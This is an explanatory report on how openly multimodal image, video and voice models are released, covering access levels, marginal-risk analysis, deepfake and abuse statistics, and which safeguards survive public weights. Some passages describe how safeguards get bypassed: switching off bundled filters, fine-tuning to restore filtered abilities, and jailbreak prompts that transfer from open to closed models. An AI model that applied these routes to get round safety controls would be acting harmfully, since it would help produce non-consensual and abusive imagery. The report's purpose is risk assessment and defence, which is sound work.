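# How open should multimodal AI models be? Staged release, access controls, liability and regulation

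## What does it mean to release a multimodal model, and what can be controlled afterwards?

A multimodal AI model takes in or produces more than one kind of material, such as text, images, video and sound. Its developer must decide how other people can use it. Some developers run the model on their own servers and let users send requests over the internet. Others publish the model's files for anyone to download, run and alter. Other arrangements fall between these two, and governments, courts and the websites that host model files all have some influence over which one a developer picks. The choice largely determines who can act when somebody uses the model to do harm. It also affects who can study the model, adapt it or compete with its developer.

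### Interpreting and generating

Some multimodal models interpret images and video. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released a family of these models, called Molmo 3, on 3 December 2026. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes them as also able to reason about the three-dimensional layout of a scene. A user can show Molmo 3 a photograph and ask how far away an object is, or where the same point appears from another angle.

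Other models generate content, such as H3, a video model that the Chinese company MiniMax published in August 2026. It has 33 billion parameters and makes clips of four to fifteen seconds with stereo sound, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI*. A single request can include nine reference images, three video clips and three audio clips, so a user can put a particular person or place in a new scene.

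Text models can libel people and write convincing scams. A generated picture, video or voice can also pass for a recording of a real person, who took no part in making it and may never learn that it exists. Consent is therefore a problem from the start, and developers handle it poorly. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that many voice-cloning services forbid users to copy a voice without the speaker's agreement, but most don't require proof of it. The same technology gives a voice back to patients who have lost theirs to disease, which is one reason few people propose banning it outright.

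### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

When a developer publishes a model, it mainly publishes the weights. A 2024 report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes these as the numerical parameters that determine which output a model gives for an input. Training sets their values by running the model on many examples. After training, the weights can be copied as a file, and a copy works as well as the original on any machine with enough memory.

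Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from nothing, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. Training an adapter costs even less. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original table of weights *W* fixed and trains only a correction *BA*, the product of two thin tables. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16 needs 131,072, less than one per cent as many. The adapter is a small file that people can trade separately from the model, and it might let the model reproduce a drawing style, a type of camera movement or one person's face. CivitAI, a site where enthusiasts exchange image and video models, reported that 446,000 adapters were trained there in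 2024, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts model releases into six levels, where debates often use only two, "open" and "closed". Solaiman works at Hugging Face, whose business is hosting downloadable models. In a fully closed system, nobody outside the developer can use the model, as with Google's image generator Imagen when Google announced it. In a gradual or staged release, the developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its text model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Hosted access gives users little more than a web page or a chat bot, as with the image generator Midjourney. Access through an API, an interface for other software, allows closer study and sometimes fine-tuning, while the developer can still track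 what users do. A downloadable model can run outside the developer's servers, but the developer withholds some component, often the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, data, code and documentation.

Staged release fits this list a little awkwardly because it is a timetable and the other five are states, so a model can be in staged release and at another level at the same time. For example, the Chinese company Sand.ai launched its video model MAGI-2 as a paid service on 25 November 2026 and promised to publish the weights as soon as it could, according to 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026). Gating can also apply at more than one level, since a developer can require people to apply before they use a hosted model or before they download one. Solaiman considers the gate on downloads unreliable, because an approved user can give the files to someone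 else, but still counts it as a barrier.

One product can also occupy several levels at once. MiniMax sells H3 through an API worldwide and has published most of the model for download. It withheld the component that turns prompts and reference material into a structured form and the module that produces 2K resolution, so a home user gets 768p at best. The licence allows commercial use only by companies with revenue under $20 million. It also excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, where anyone who wants to run the weights must apply for a separate one. In a question-and-answer page, *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax attributes the American exclusion to its copyright litigation with Hollywood studios and the others to unsettled rules on AI video.

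Terms like these explain why "open-weight" and "open source" mean different things. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes that people nonetheless use "open source" for both of the last two levels, provided that anyone may download the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, also requires freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. H3's licence alone disqualifies it. Molmo 3 comes much closer, with published data and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, although 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) noted a day after the release that the training code was not yet available. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, reports the accusation that firms are "open washing" when they claim the label without meeting the definition. The distinction matters a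 good deal for research, since nobody can fully reproduce a model from its weights. It matters less for controlling misuse, since anyone who has the weights can run and change the model, whatever else the developer withheld.

### Being released and being usable

Two years after the gradient, Solaiman and a larger group of co-authors argued that it overlooked that a developer can release a component hardly anyone is able to use. They therefore separate release from access, and break access into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill required) and utility (whether the model does what a given person needs, in a language they speak). Their example of a costly open model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a text model. Running even a compressed version takes at least eight data-centre graphics processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the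 servers. A closed model with a simple chat window reaches far more people, including people with bad intentions and no technical skill.

Hardware requirements protect much less against the misuse of many image and video models, because these models are smaller. Ai2 recommends a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory for the smaller Molmo 3 and 24 for the larger. Open Source For You gives 16 gigabytes as the starting point for LTX-2.5, an open-weight video generator. H3 is harder to run, because its 33 billion weights take up about 66 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary consumer card holds. But outsiders began working on this soon after the release. The Chinese technology reporter 江 (2026), in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权*, describes how Comfy Org, the group behind a popular program for running image and video models, cut the memory H3 needs so that it fits more consumer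 cards. A programmer known as antirez wrote a version for Apple computers, and a university project called FastVideo made generation faster.

The developer decides whether to release a model, but after release, outsiders keep making it easier to access. An assessment based only on who can run the model on the day of publication will therefore tend to understate who can run it six months later.

### Five powers

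A company that hosts a model can do five things about misuse that a company which has published the weights mostly cannot.

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests | The developer can check every prompt and every output on its own servers | The developer can supply a filter, and the user decides whether to run it |
| Seeing misuse | The developer can log and review activity | The developer may see downloads, but not what people make on their own machines |
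| Suspending users | The developer can close an account | A person with a copy needs no account |
| Patching faults | One update reaches every user | The developer can publish a better version, and old copies keep working |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can take down its own page, and existing copies survive |

MiniMax defends its licence by saying that it can enforce safeguards on the API, which runs on its own servers, but not on the weights once they leave its servers. It therefore offers the API everywhere and restricts the weights.

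Two image generators from 2022 give some idea of the practical difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April and kept it on its own servers. As Kamachee and colleagues recount, the company filtered prompts and outputs, required registration, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system. Researchers got past some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August, with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images. Users could switch off the filter, nobody could enforce the agreement, and modified versions became effective tools for making such images. The contrast suggests that hosting helped, but training data must explain some of the gap, because OpenAI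 had removed explicit material from its data, while Stability AI trained on a loosely curated collection that contained a lot of it.

A developer that hosts its model may still use its controls poorly, and those controls may not be enough. As Solaiman notes, a filter may be unable to tell a consensual image from a non-consensual one, because consent isn't visible in the image. Customers can also override a closed model's safeguards if the hosting company lets them fine-tune it through its API. The controls have drawbacks for honest users too, because monitoring lets someone else read what they submit, and the company can change or retire a model that their work depends on. A hospital that runs open weights on its own computers can keep patient data on site and use the same version for as long as it likes.

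### Why opening is irreversible

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights a year later, but it cannot withdraw the weights once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" and treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Some of its authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so people who otherwise disagree about openness agree on this point.

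Copying makes a released model hard to withdraw. A site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but people who have already downloaded the files can share them by other means. One such means is BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system that no single party controls, which Mistral AI itself used to release its text model Mixtral 8x7B. Copying also limits patches, because a corrected version helps only where the people who hold the old one choose to replace it.

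Waiting has value because a developer that still holds the weights can choose whether to release them, and it may learn something in the meantime. But holding back a model does little good when an equally capable one is already free to download. The weights can also leak while the developer waits. Stability AI meant to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, but the weights leaked twelve days in.

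Removing a model can still help even though copies of it are permanent. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests can work. These requests become less effective as a model shrinks to fit a home computer, and H3's users have been pushing it in that direction.

### Along the supply chain

When a developer releases a model's weights, some of the five powers disappear and others pass to whoever runs the model next. Kamachee and colleagues trace open video models along a chain from developer to hosting platform to modifier to application to user, and regard developers and platforms as the bottlenecks. Few organisations occupy those two positions, while many people are further down the chain. The chain also loops, because modifiers upload their altered versions to the platforms and other people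 alter those again.

H3 has already gone through this whole process. At the start, MiniMax chose the training data and the tests, decided which parts to hold back and wrote the licence. Since then its influence has been mostly legal, and strongest over companies with something to lose. 江 reports that the recent commercial projects built on H3, including one from a team linked to the chip-maker Nvidia, involve licensing from MiniMax. Holding back components delayed others for only a limited time. By early November the Nvidia-linked team had released a tool that regenerates low-resolution video at 2K and 4K, which fills much of the gap left by the missing module.

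Hugging Face, which hosts H3, can require an account or an agreement before a download, and can remove H3 or any version derived from it. The scale makes this hard. A little over three weeks after release, H3 had more than 300 public derivatives and more than 24 million downloads, though some people may have downloaded it more than once.

The American video company Pika is one of the modifiers. It trained H3 further so that the model needs only six processing steps and accepts up to twelve references, then published the result in October as Pika-H3-Flex. A modifier decides whether the original safeguards survive its changes and whether to share the result. Pika also runs an application. According to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026), people who download the weights can make video at 480p or 768p but need Pika's own API for higher resolution.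 Pika can filter, monitor, suspend, patch and withdraw what it offers through that API, much as MiniMax can with its own, but it has no such control over people who downloaded the weights.

Users are at the end of the chain. If they use the model through an application, they are subject to whatever rules it enforces. If they run a modified copy at home, the remaining controls are the law and the sites where the finished video is posted.

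## What do open image, video and voice models add, in benefit and in harm?

A person who runs a modified video model at home can make clips that the developer would have blocked on its own servers, but might have got a similar result anyway from photo-editing software, an older model or a hosted service with weak filters. Publishing the weights adds only the harm that would not have happened otherwise, which researchers call marginal risk. The same test applies to the benefits, because some of the people who gain from an open model would have managed nearly as well with a hosted one.

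### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a test in six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works out:

1. **The threat:** what the misuse is, who would attempt it, and with what skill and money.
2. **Existing risk:** how much of it happens without open models.
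3. **Existing defences:** which laws, filters and takedown systems already limit it.
4. **Added risk:** what evidence there is that open models make something new possible, or get past those defences.
5. **Ease of defence:** how far people could absorb the increase with new or better defences, including ones built with open models.
6. **Uncertainty:** which assumptions the answer depends on, such as how fast models will improve.

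The added risk in step four depends heavily on what the analyst compares the open model with. The baseline can be the world as it is, or a world in which the developer offered the same model only as a hosted service. The added risk is *R*(open) − *R*(baseline), where *R* is the harm that remains after people have adapted their defences. A voice model might add a great deal to what an ordinary person can do with audio-editing software, but almost nothing to what a hosted service with weak safeguards already sells. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that hosted models are safe.

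They applied the test to seven earlier studies, each of a different misuse, and found that six left at least one step incomplete. The exception was Thiel and colleagues' 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A study with an incomplete step can still be right, but it cannot show on its own that open models raised the risk. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

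The test's inventors acknowledge that it covers only kinds of misuse somebody has already thought of, and that it gives no rule for trading added risk against benefits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises another objection, which it calls the "boiling frog" problem. If each of twenty releases raises a risk by 3 per cent over the one before, the total increase is 81 per cent, even though no single release looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing the total risk with a fixed limit, but somebody has to choose that limit.

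### Intimate images, cloned voices and political fakes

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Mostly individuals and online groups make it, and they target acquaintances as well as public figures. They were making it long before open image models existed, using Photoshop or face-swapping programs, and by 2020 a single chat bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The defences consisted largely of removing images after they appeared, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinated takedowns across platforms.

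Users could fine-tune open models on a particular person, and once somebody had shared the result, other people needed no skill to use it. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" here and that good defences would be hard to build, because many image generators already ran on a laptop or a phone. They still thought it feasible to crack down on models tailored to making intimate images of real people, and on the images themselves. Their conclusion about marginal risk assumes that hosted services block requests for such images, which xAI's hosted model Grok failed to do on a large scale around the start of 2026.

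Later developers can also use marginal risk as an excuse, since restraint can seem pointless once one capable video model is free to download. Kamachee and colleagues reject this "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, arguing that many perpetrators are minors, who may give up if the tool takes more effort to find and use. They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. The parallel is loose, since a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, but it shows that modest obstacles can change what casual users do.

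The case against open weights is weaker for voice-cloning fraud. Fraudsters were phoning people and posing as a relative or a manager to ask for money before they had AI, so the existing risk is far from zero. Kapoor and colleagues found that Ovadya and Whittlestone, in a 2019 study, described the threat clearly but said little about the damage such scams were doing at the time, and hardly compared open tools with closed ones. Many hosted voice-cloning services ask for no proof of consent, so a fraudster may gain little from having the weights. Whichever tool made the voice, the target can ring back on a known number, and a bank can delay an unusual payment.

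Even a reliable total of the money lost to voice-cloning scams would not show how much open-weight models contribute to those losses. Investigators would also have to separate the calls fraudsters made with open models from those they made with hosted ones, which is difficult when the only record of a call is the victim's memory.

Political deepfakes are fabricated pictures, videos or recordings of candidates and officials. The closest study that Kapoor and colleagues assessed, by Musser in 2023, was about language models in influence operations. It showed that the models made propaganda cheaper to write, but not that the propaganda worked. It also left out the cost of spreading propaganda, which includes running false accounts and avoiding moderation. Kapoor and colleagues expected this to exceed the cost of writing. Their reasoning also applies to video, but less strongly, because faking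 a convincing video without AI costs much more than writing a paragraph.

Open weights add some harm when people use these models to make fakes. A hosted service can refuse to depict a named politician, and Tse and colleagues point out that it can also attach a watermark or other label to each clip as it generates it. People who run open models can remove these labels, which makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise a fake. How much harm this adds depends on whether platforms and viewers use the labels.

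The three answers differ largely because each harm depends on different things happening after someone makes the fake. A political deepfake does damage only if people believe it, and a fraudulent call only if someone pays, so platforms, journalists and banks can still prevent much of the damage. An intimate image can do serious harm when a dozen classmates see it, even if they all know it is fake. There are fewer chances to stop that harm later, so it matters more how easy the model was to obtain.

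### Which models people use

The best evidence on which open video models people use for sexual content comes from Kamachee and colleagues. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, and grouped them into ten families, including Alibaba's Wan 2.x, Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, Tencent's HunyuanVideo, Lightricks's LTX-Video and Nvidia's Cosmos. They considered more than 50 sites, apps and chat servers, and kept those where they could count results for each model: six Reddit forums, the model-sharing site CivitAI, and an archive of CivitAI models.

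On Reddit, they searched for each model's name in three forums for explicit AI content and three for other AI content. On CivitAI and the archive, they searched for models twice, with the explicit-content filter off and then on, and counted the difference as explicit models. To count explicit videos on CivitAI, they selected each model and searched for three explicit words. To count the other videos, they turned the filter on and searched without any words. Wan's shares were as follows.

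| What they counted | Wan's share of non-explicit results | Wan's share of explicit results |
|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| Models on CivitAI and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Videos on CivitAI | 90.6% | 94.1% |

The last row has the most striking number but is the weakest evidence that Wan particularly suits sexual content. Wan made 94 per cent of the explicit videos and 91 per cent of the non-explicit ones, so its general popularity explains most of its dominance. Even if Wan had made all the explicit videos, its share would have been only 1.1 times its share of the non-explicit ones. The other two rows show a larger difference. Popularity can't be the whole explanation, because LTX-Video made 6 per cent of the non-explicit videos on CivitAI and 1 per cent of the explicit ones.

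The shares also cover only the open families that Kamachee and colleagues could count, just four in the case of CivitAI videos, so they don't measure how much explicit video comes from hosted models. Search results only count mentions, and words such as "Wan" and "Cosmos" can turn up in posts about something else. The biggest assumption is that explicit content is a proxy for abuse. The researchers did not look for NCII itself, for legal and ethical reasons, and much explicit material shows no real people or shows people who consented.

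Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on an anonymous forum where people post a photograph of someone and ask others to turn it into sexual material. Over 41 days from late January to early March 2026, they collected 80,366 posts, and their software identified 24,105 AI-made sexual items, including 8,203 videos. They checked 200 of the videos by hand and found that over 98 per cent were AI-generated sexual content. To trace each video to a model, they ran a commercial detector on five of its frames and took the majority result.

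The detector attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan and 7.3 per cent to HunyuanVideo, the next most common. Wan's share was 61.0 per cent for videos of celebrities and 70.7 per cent for videos of other people. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4 per cent of fully AI-generated images.

Wan had a large lead in videos of both celebrities and other victims, but for still images the choice of model depended much more on the target. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, was used for 36 per cent of the celebrity images but only 18 per cent of the others. Cui and colleagues attribute this difference to the many adapters that people have made for particular celebrities. An earlier study they cite found that training such an adapter takes about 20 photographs. A model that turns an image into a video needs only one, so people who have never been in the public eye can become targets.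 Of the 16,876 requests on the board, 75 per cent were for people whom the software did not identify as celebrities.

Cui and colleagues describe a shift towards private individuals, who made up 55.8 per cent of targets on this board, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. Some of that difference may come from where researchers looked, because a major site in the earlier work allowed only celebrity targets. The classifier that separated celebrities from others was also only 88 per cent accurate in a test on 100 images.

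The forum study shows that people do use open video models to abuse real people, which the search counts could only suggest. It has no sample of ordinary videos, so it can't show whether these users favour Wan more than other people do. Removing Wan would not necessarily eliminate the two-thirds of videos made with it, since some users would move to HunyuanVideo or another model. The study also leaves out private groups and ready-made "nudification" websites. The analysis firm Graphika found that 34 of these sites drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Kapoor and colleagues credit Graphika with showing that open models drove the sites' growth, but note that it did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

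### What the abuse figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its figures for AI-generated material are among the most widely quoted, but their growth rates vary widely depending on what is counted. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* covers only videos, while its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) also includes still images. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can contain many items. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the charity's count of images for the first half of 2026.

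| Unit | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic AI videos | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | 265 times as many |
| Photorealistic AI images and videos together | About 7,040 in 2024 (worked out from the 14% rise) | 8,029 in 2025 | 14% more |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 | 154% more |
| AI images | 4,512 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | 40% more, in half the time |

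The 265-fold rise in AI videos started from almost nothing, and they still made up only about 5 per cent of the 63,682 criminal videos that IWF assessed in 2025. The combined total of AI images and videos rose by just 14 per cent, which implies that the number of still images fell by about a third that year before climbing steeply in 2026. These swings may partly reflect where analysts looked, since IWF counts only what it finds. That would less easily explain why IWF put 65 per cent of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe class under British law, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

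In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. This category is broader than the IWF's because it includes guides to grooming children and "nudify" apps as well as AI-generated CSAM, so a report does not necessarily involve generated imagery.

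Children also report images of themselves. IWF and the counselling service Childline run a British helpline for under-18s whose nude or sexual images have spread, or might spread, online. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) reports that its analysts confirmed more faked imagery in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This count includes images altered without AI.

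The problem is growing, but none of these totals separates open models from hosted ones, so we can't tell from them how much of it was caused by publishing weights. IWF's analysts describe offenders who make and share models of known victims, which requires weights that people can download and train. They also describe websites that need only one photograph of a child, whose users never handle any weights. The most direct attribution comes from an older study, published by Thiel and colleagues in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues report that it traced most of the AI-generated CSAM it examined to Stable Diffusion and its derivatives.

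### Scrutiny and safety research

Outsiders can examine an open model without asking its developer's permission. Open training data allows similar scrutiny, as one well-documented case involving image models shows. LAION released LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions from the web, in March 2022, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other generators. In December 2023 Thiel showed that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and LAION issued a cleaned version in August 2024. An outsider could discover the material because the collection was public, but the discovery came 21 months after the release, when developers had already trained models on the data.

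Publishing weights alone does less for scrutiny, because it lets researchers test what the model does but not find out what it was trained on or how its developer tried to make it safe. Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of all ten video model families about their safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and received one brief reply. Developers of open models tended to disclose more than developers of closed ones in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, but the index compares companies, so it doesn't show that releasing weights made them more forthcoming.

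The case is stronger for research that has to examine or alter a model's internal workings. Interpretability researchers need this access to explain a model's behaviour. So do people who develop "unlearning", which edits a trained model to suppress an ability such as making explicit images. Kamachee and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers on unlearning in image and video generators, including several on ways to defeat it. Work on open models can also expose faults in closed ones. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that prompts designed to bypass the safeguards of open language models also worked on closed ones, a finding that helps developers fix the fault but also helps attackers exploit it.

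Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and do legitimate work that a hosted model's filters can block. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate the behaviour of social media users, including toxic posts. A developer could preserve some of these benefits by giving weights only to approved researchers. But it would then be deciding who may study its product, which makes the scrutiny less independent and so less valuable.

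### Private images, health and small languages

People show multimodal models things they would not willingly send to a company. A blind person who wants a description of a letter or a bathroom shelf has to photograph it first. An open model can describe the photo on the user's own machine, without an internet connection. Kapoor and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both count this among the main benefits of open models. The benefit follows directly from how the software runs, but it would take statistical studies to find out how many people use open models this way and whether their results are as good as with a hosted model.

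A hosted service could also support many of the medical and accessibility uses of open models, including synthetic voices for patients who can no longer speak. An open voice model gives patients more control, because they can keep using the same voice if a company raises its prices or closes. Specialists can also adapt open models. Kapoor and colleagues list medical question-answering models that researchers built on open weights, though the existence of these models doesn't show that patients are better off.

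Open weights are especially useful for languages with few speakers, because large companies have little commercial reason to serve them. A university or local firm can fine-tune an open model on recordings or texts it has gathered, without sharing them with anyone. Kapoor and colleagues point to work that advanced the state of the art in Thai, though Thai has tens of millions of speakers. For much smaller languages, the shortage of data may matter more than access to weights.

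### Price and competition

Open weights spare a new company the cost of training a model from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2, a family of text models that Meta released in 2023, cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours on data-centre graphics processors at $1.80 an hour. Pika avoided this kind of cost by building its video model on H3.

It is less clear whether consumers pay less or get more choice as a result. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues called the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and urged competition regulators to measure it. A year later the *International AI Safety Report* listed the question of whether open releases help or harm competition as a key evidence gap. They could harm it because a company that gives its model away can turn its own tools into the industry standard. The Centre for Future Generations, a European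 think tank, also finds few studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models, so its *Beyond the binary* uses figures for open science and open-source software instead. Those figures are an unreliable guide because volunteers can maintain a software library but can't easily pay for the next round of training.

The evidence that open models offer real alternatives is stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. A customer who can accept last year's quality can therefore switch to an open model, which should restrain prices. The narrow gap also makes dangerous abilities available sooner to people who want to misuse them.

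Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to reduce the risk that everyone depends on the same few systems, because users can customise them in different ways. Tse and colleagues worry instead that if many products share one open base model, they will inherit its flaws, and nobody will be able to push a fix to all of them. Among the open model families that Kamachee and colleagues could count, Wan accounted for 91 per cent of ordinary videos on CivitAI, even though users could choose among several free models. This suggests that the worry is justified for video.

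## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Suppose a law orders developers to block requests for intimate images of real people. A company that hosts its model can check each request, but one that has published the weights can only supply the checking software and hope that people run it. If the law instead orders developers to keep explicit images out of the training data, both companies can comply, because they filter the data before release.

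Tse and colleagues adapted the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, a set of safety procedures from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, for open models. Many of the framework's procedures assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. According to CFG, the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they can hardly monitor misuse afterwards. How much such rules achieve depends on how well the safeguards work once other people can alter the model.

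### Filters around the model

Filters that check prompts or generated images are separate programs, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. *HOSE* (2026) describes both kinds of filter for Stable Diffusion and treats them as a necessary but superficial first line of defence.

Such filters can still be useful to businesses that run an open model for other people. If the developer publishes a good filter with the weights, app operators that want to obey the law can install it instead of building their own, which makes compliance cheaper.

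### Safeguards in the weights

Developers can also try to change what the model can do. They can filter certain material out of the training data, or suppress an ability after training through unlearning, also called concept erasure. They can also use tamper-resistant training, which researchers often call immunisation, to make it harder for later fine-tuning to restore the ability.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, offer a way to measure such a safeguard. They add up the time that misuse takes:

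*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*

Here *t*₁ is the time to adapt the model, *t*₂ is the time to make and check one image, and *Q* is the number of attempts a person needs for a good chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Suppose a safeguard cuts *r* to one in a thousand. A user then needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. On a hosted service, the operator has plenty of time to notice 3,000 suspicious requests and close the account. On a home computer that makes an image every ten seconds, the same attempts take a little over eight hours, and no operator can intervene. A developer can therefore protect a hosted model by making *Q* large, but an open model also needs a large *t*₁. Creţu and colleagues suggest that adapting an open model for misuse should take about as much effort as training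 one from scratch. At present, adapting an image model usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor.

### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

The best real-world evidence on data filtering comes from two versions of Stable Diffusion, both released with open weights. Stability AI trained the 1.x models on weakly filtered images from LAION-5B. In November 2022, three months after the first release, it published version 2.0, which it had trained on a subset of LAION-5B after removing adult content with LAION's filter. Kamachee and colleagues later compared what people had made with the two versions on CivitAI.

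| Count on CivitAI | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x |
|---|---|---|
| Image results for three explicit search terms | More than 179,345 | 128 |
| Explicit fine-tuned variants | 37,075 | 186 |
| Explicit variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The first row shows a gap of at least 1,400 to one. The true gap is probably wider, because CivitAI stops counting at 100,000 results and one of the searches for 1.x reached that limit. But most of the gap reflects how few people used 2.x for anything. The ratios in the last row imply that 1.x had about 76,000 non-explicit variants and 2.x about 930, a difference of roughly 80 to one in material the filter was not meant to affect.

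The ratios are a fairer comparison because they account for each version's popularity. About a third of the 1.x variants were explicit, compared with a sixth of the 2.x variants. The filtered model therefore attracted about half as much explicit work in proportion to its use, a substantial reduction, but much smaller than the raw counts suggest.

The filter itself may have made 2.x unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who said people had abandoned 2.x because it could not make explicit images, and that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. If the filter drove these users away, the low total is partly a result of filtering, and the ratios understate how much filtering reduced explicit use of 2.x. But those users could go back to 1.x, which Stability AI could not withdraw, so much of the explicit work probably moved to another model. A few Reddit posts can't show how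 many people left because of the filter, and Stability AI changed other features of the model at the same time.

Whatever the exact cause, the episode suggests that filtering can put a developer at a disadvantage. Hobbyists build tools and adapters for the model that most other hobbyists use, so a model that loses one large group of users becomes less attractive to the rest. If only one developer filters, it risks losing its users to a rival that does not. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that risk for new models, but older unfiltered models would still compete with them.

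### The limits of filtering

A developer's statement that it filtered its data reveals little about how well the filter worked. In its technical report on Wan 2.1, Alibaba said it had scored all the training data for explicit content and filtered it, but gave no further details. Wan nevertheless became the leading open model for explicit video. Outsiders can't tell whether the filter was lenient or users added the missing ability through fine-tuning.

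Creţu and colleagues tested dataset filtering. Child-safety organisations recommend that developers keep pictures of children out of datasets that also contain adult sexual content. Removing only illegal images is not enough, because an image model can combine two things it has only seen separately. Several large companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow the recommendations.

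Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 automated ways to detect children in captioned images. The best found 94 per cent of these images, so it would miss millions in a typical training set of billions. The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the models with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but at most twelve prompts still gave a high chance of success. Fine-tuning removed the remaining protection, and could do so even with a perfect filter. They conclude that current methods of filtering out children give "no protection to open-weight models".

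The filtering also made the models worse at innocent tasks. They had more trouble producing a playground on request and were less likely to show a young woman in response to "woman" or "mother". Broader filtering impairs models more. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model, trained by Nichol and colleagues without any pictures of people, that could not produce people at all.

This experiment does not settle whether developers should filter out explicit images, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.x. Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". But they note that other researchers later obtained explicit images from the Stable Diffusion 2.x models also.

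Filtering training data has worked better for text than for images. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained without material on biological threats resisted hostile fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens (word fragments). Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long, though none of the defences withstood attacks that combined several methods. Filtering probably works better for text because the model has more to relearn. Biological threats are a specialised body of knowledge, while an image model that can draw people in ordinary scenes already has most of what it needs to draw them in explicit ones.

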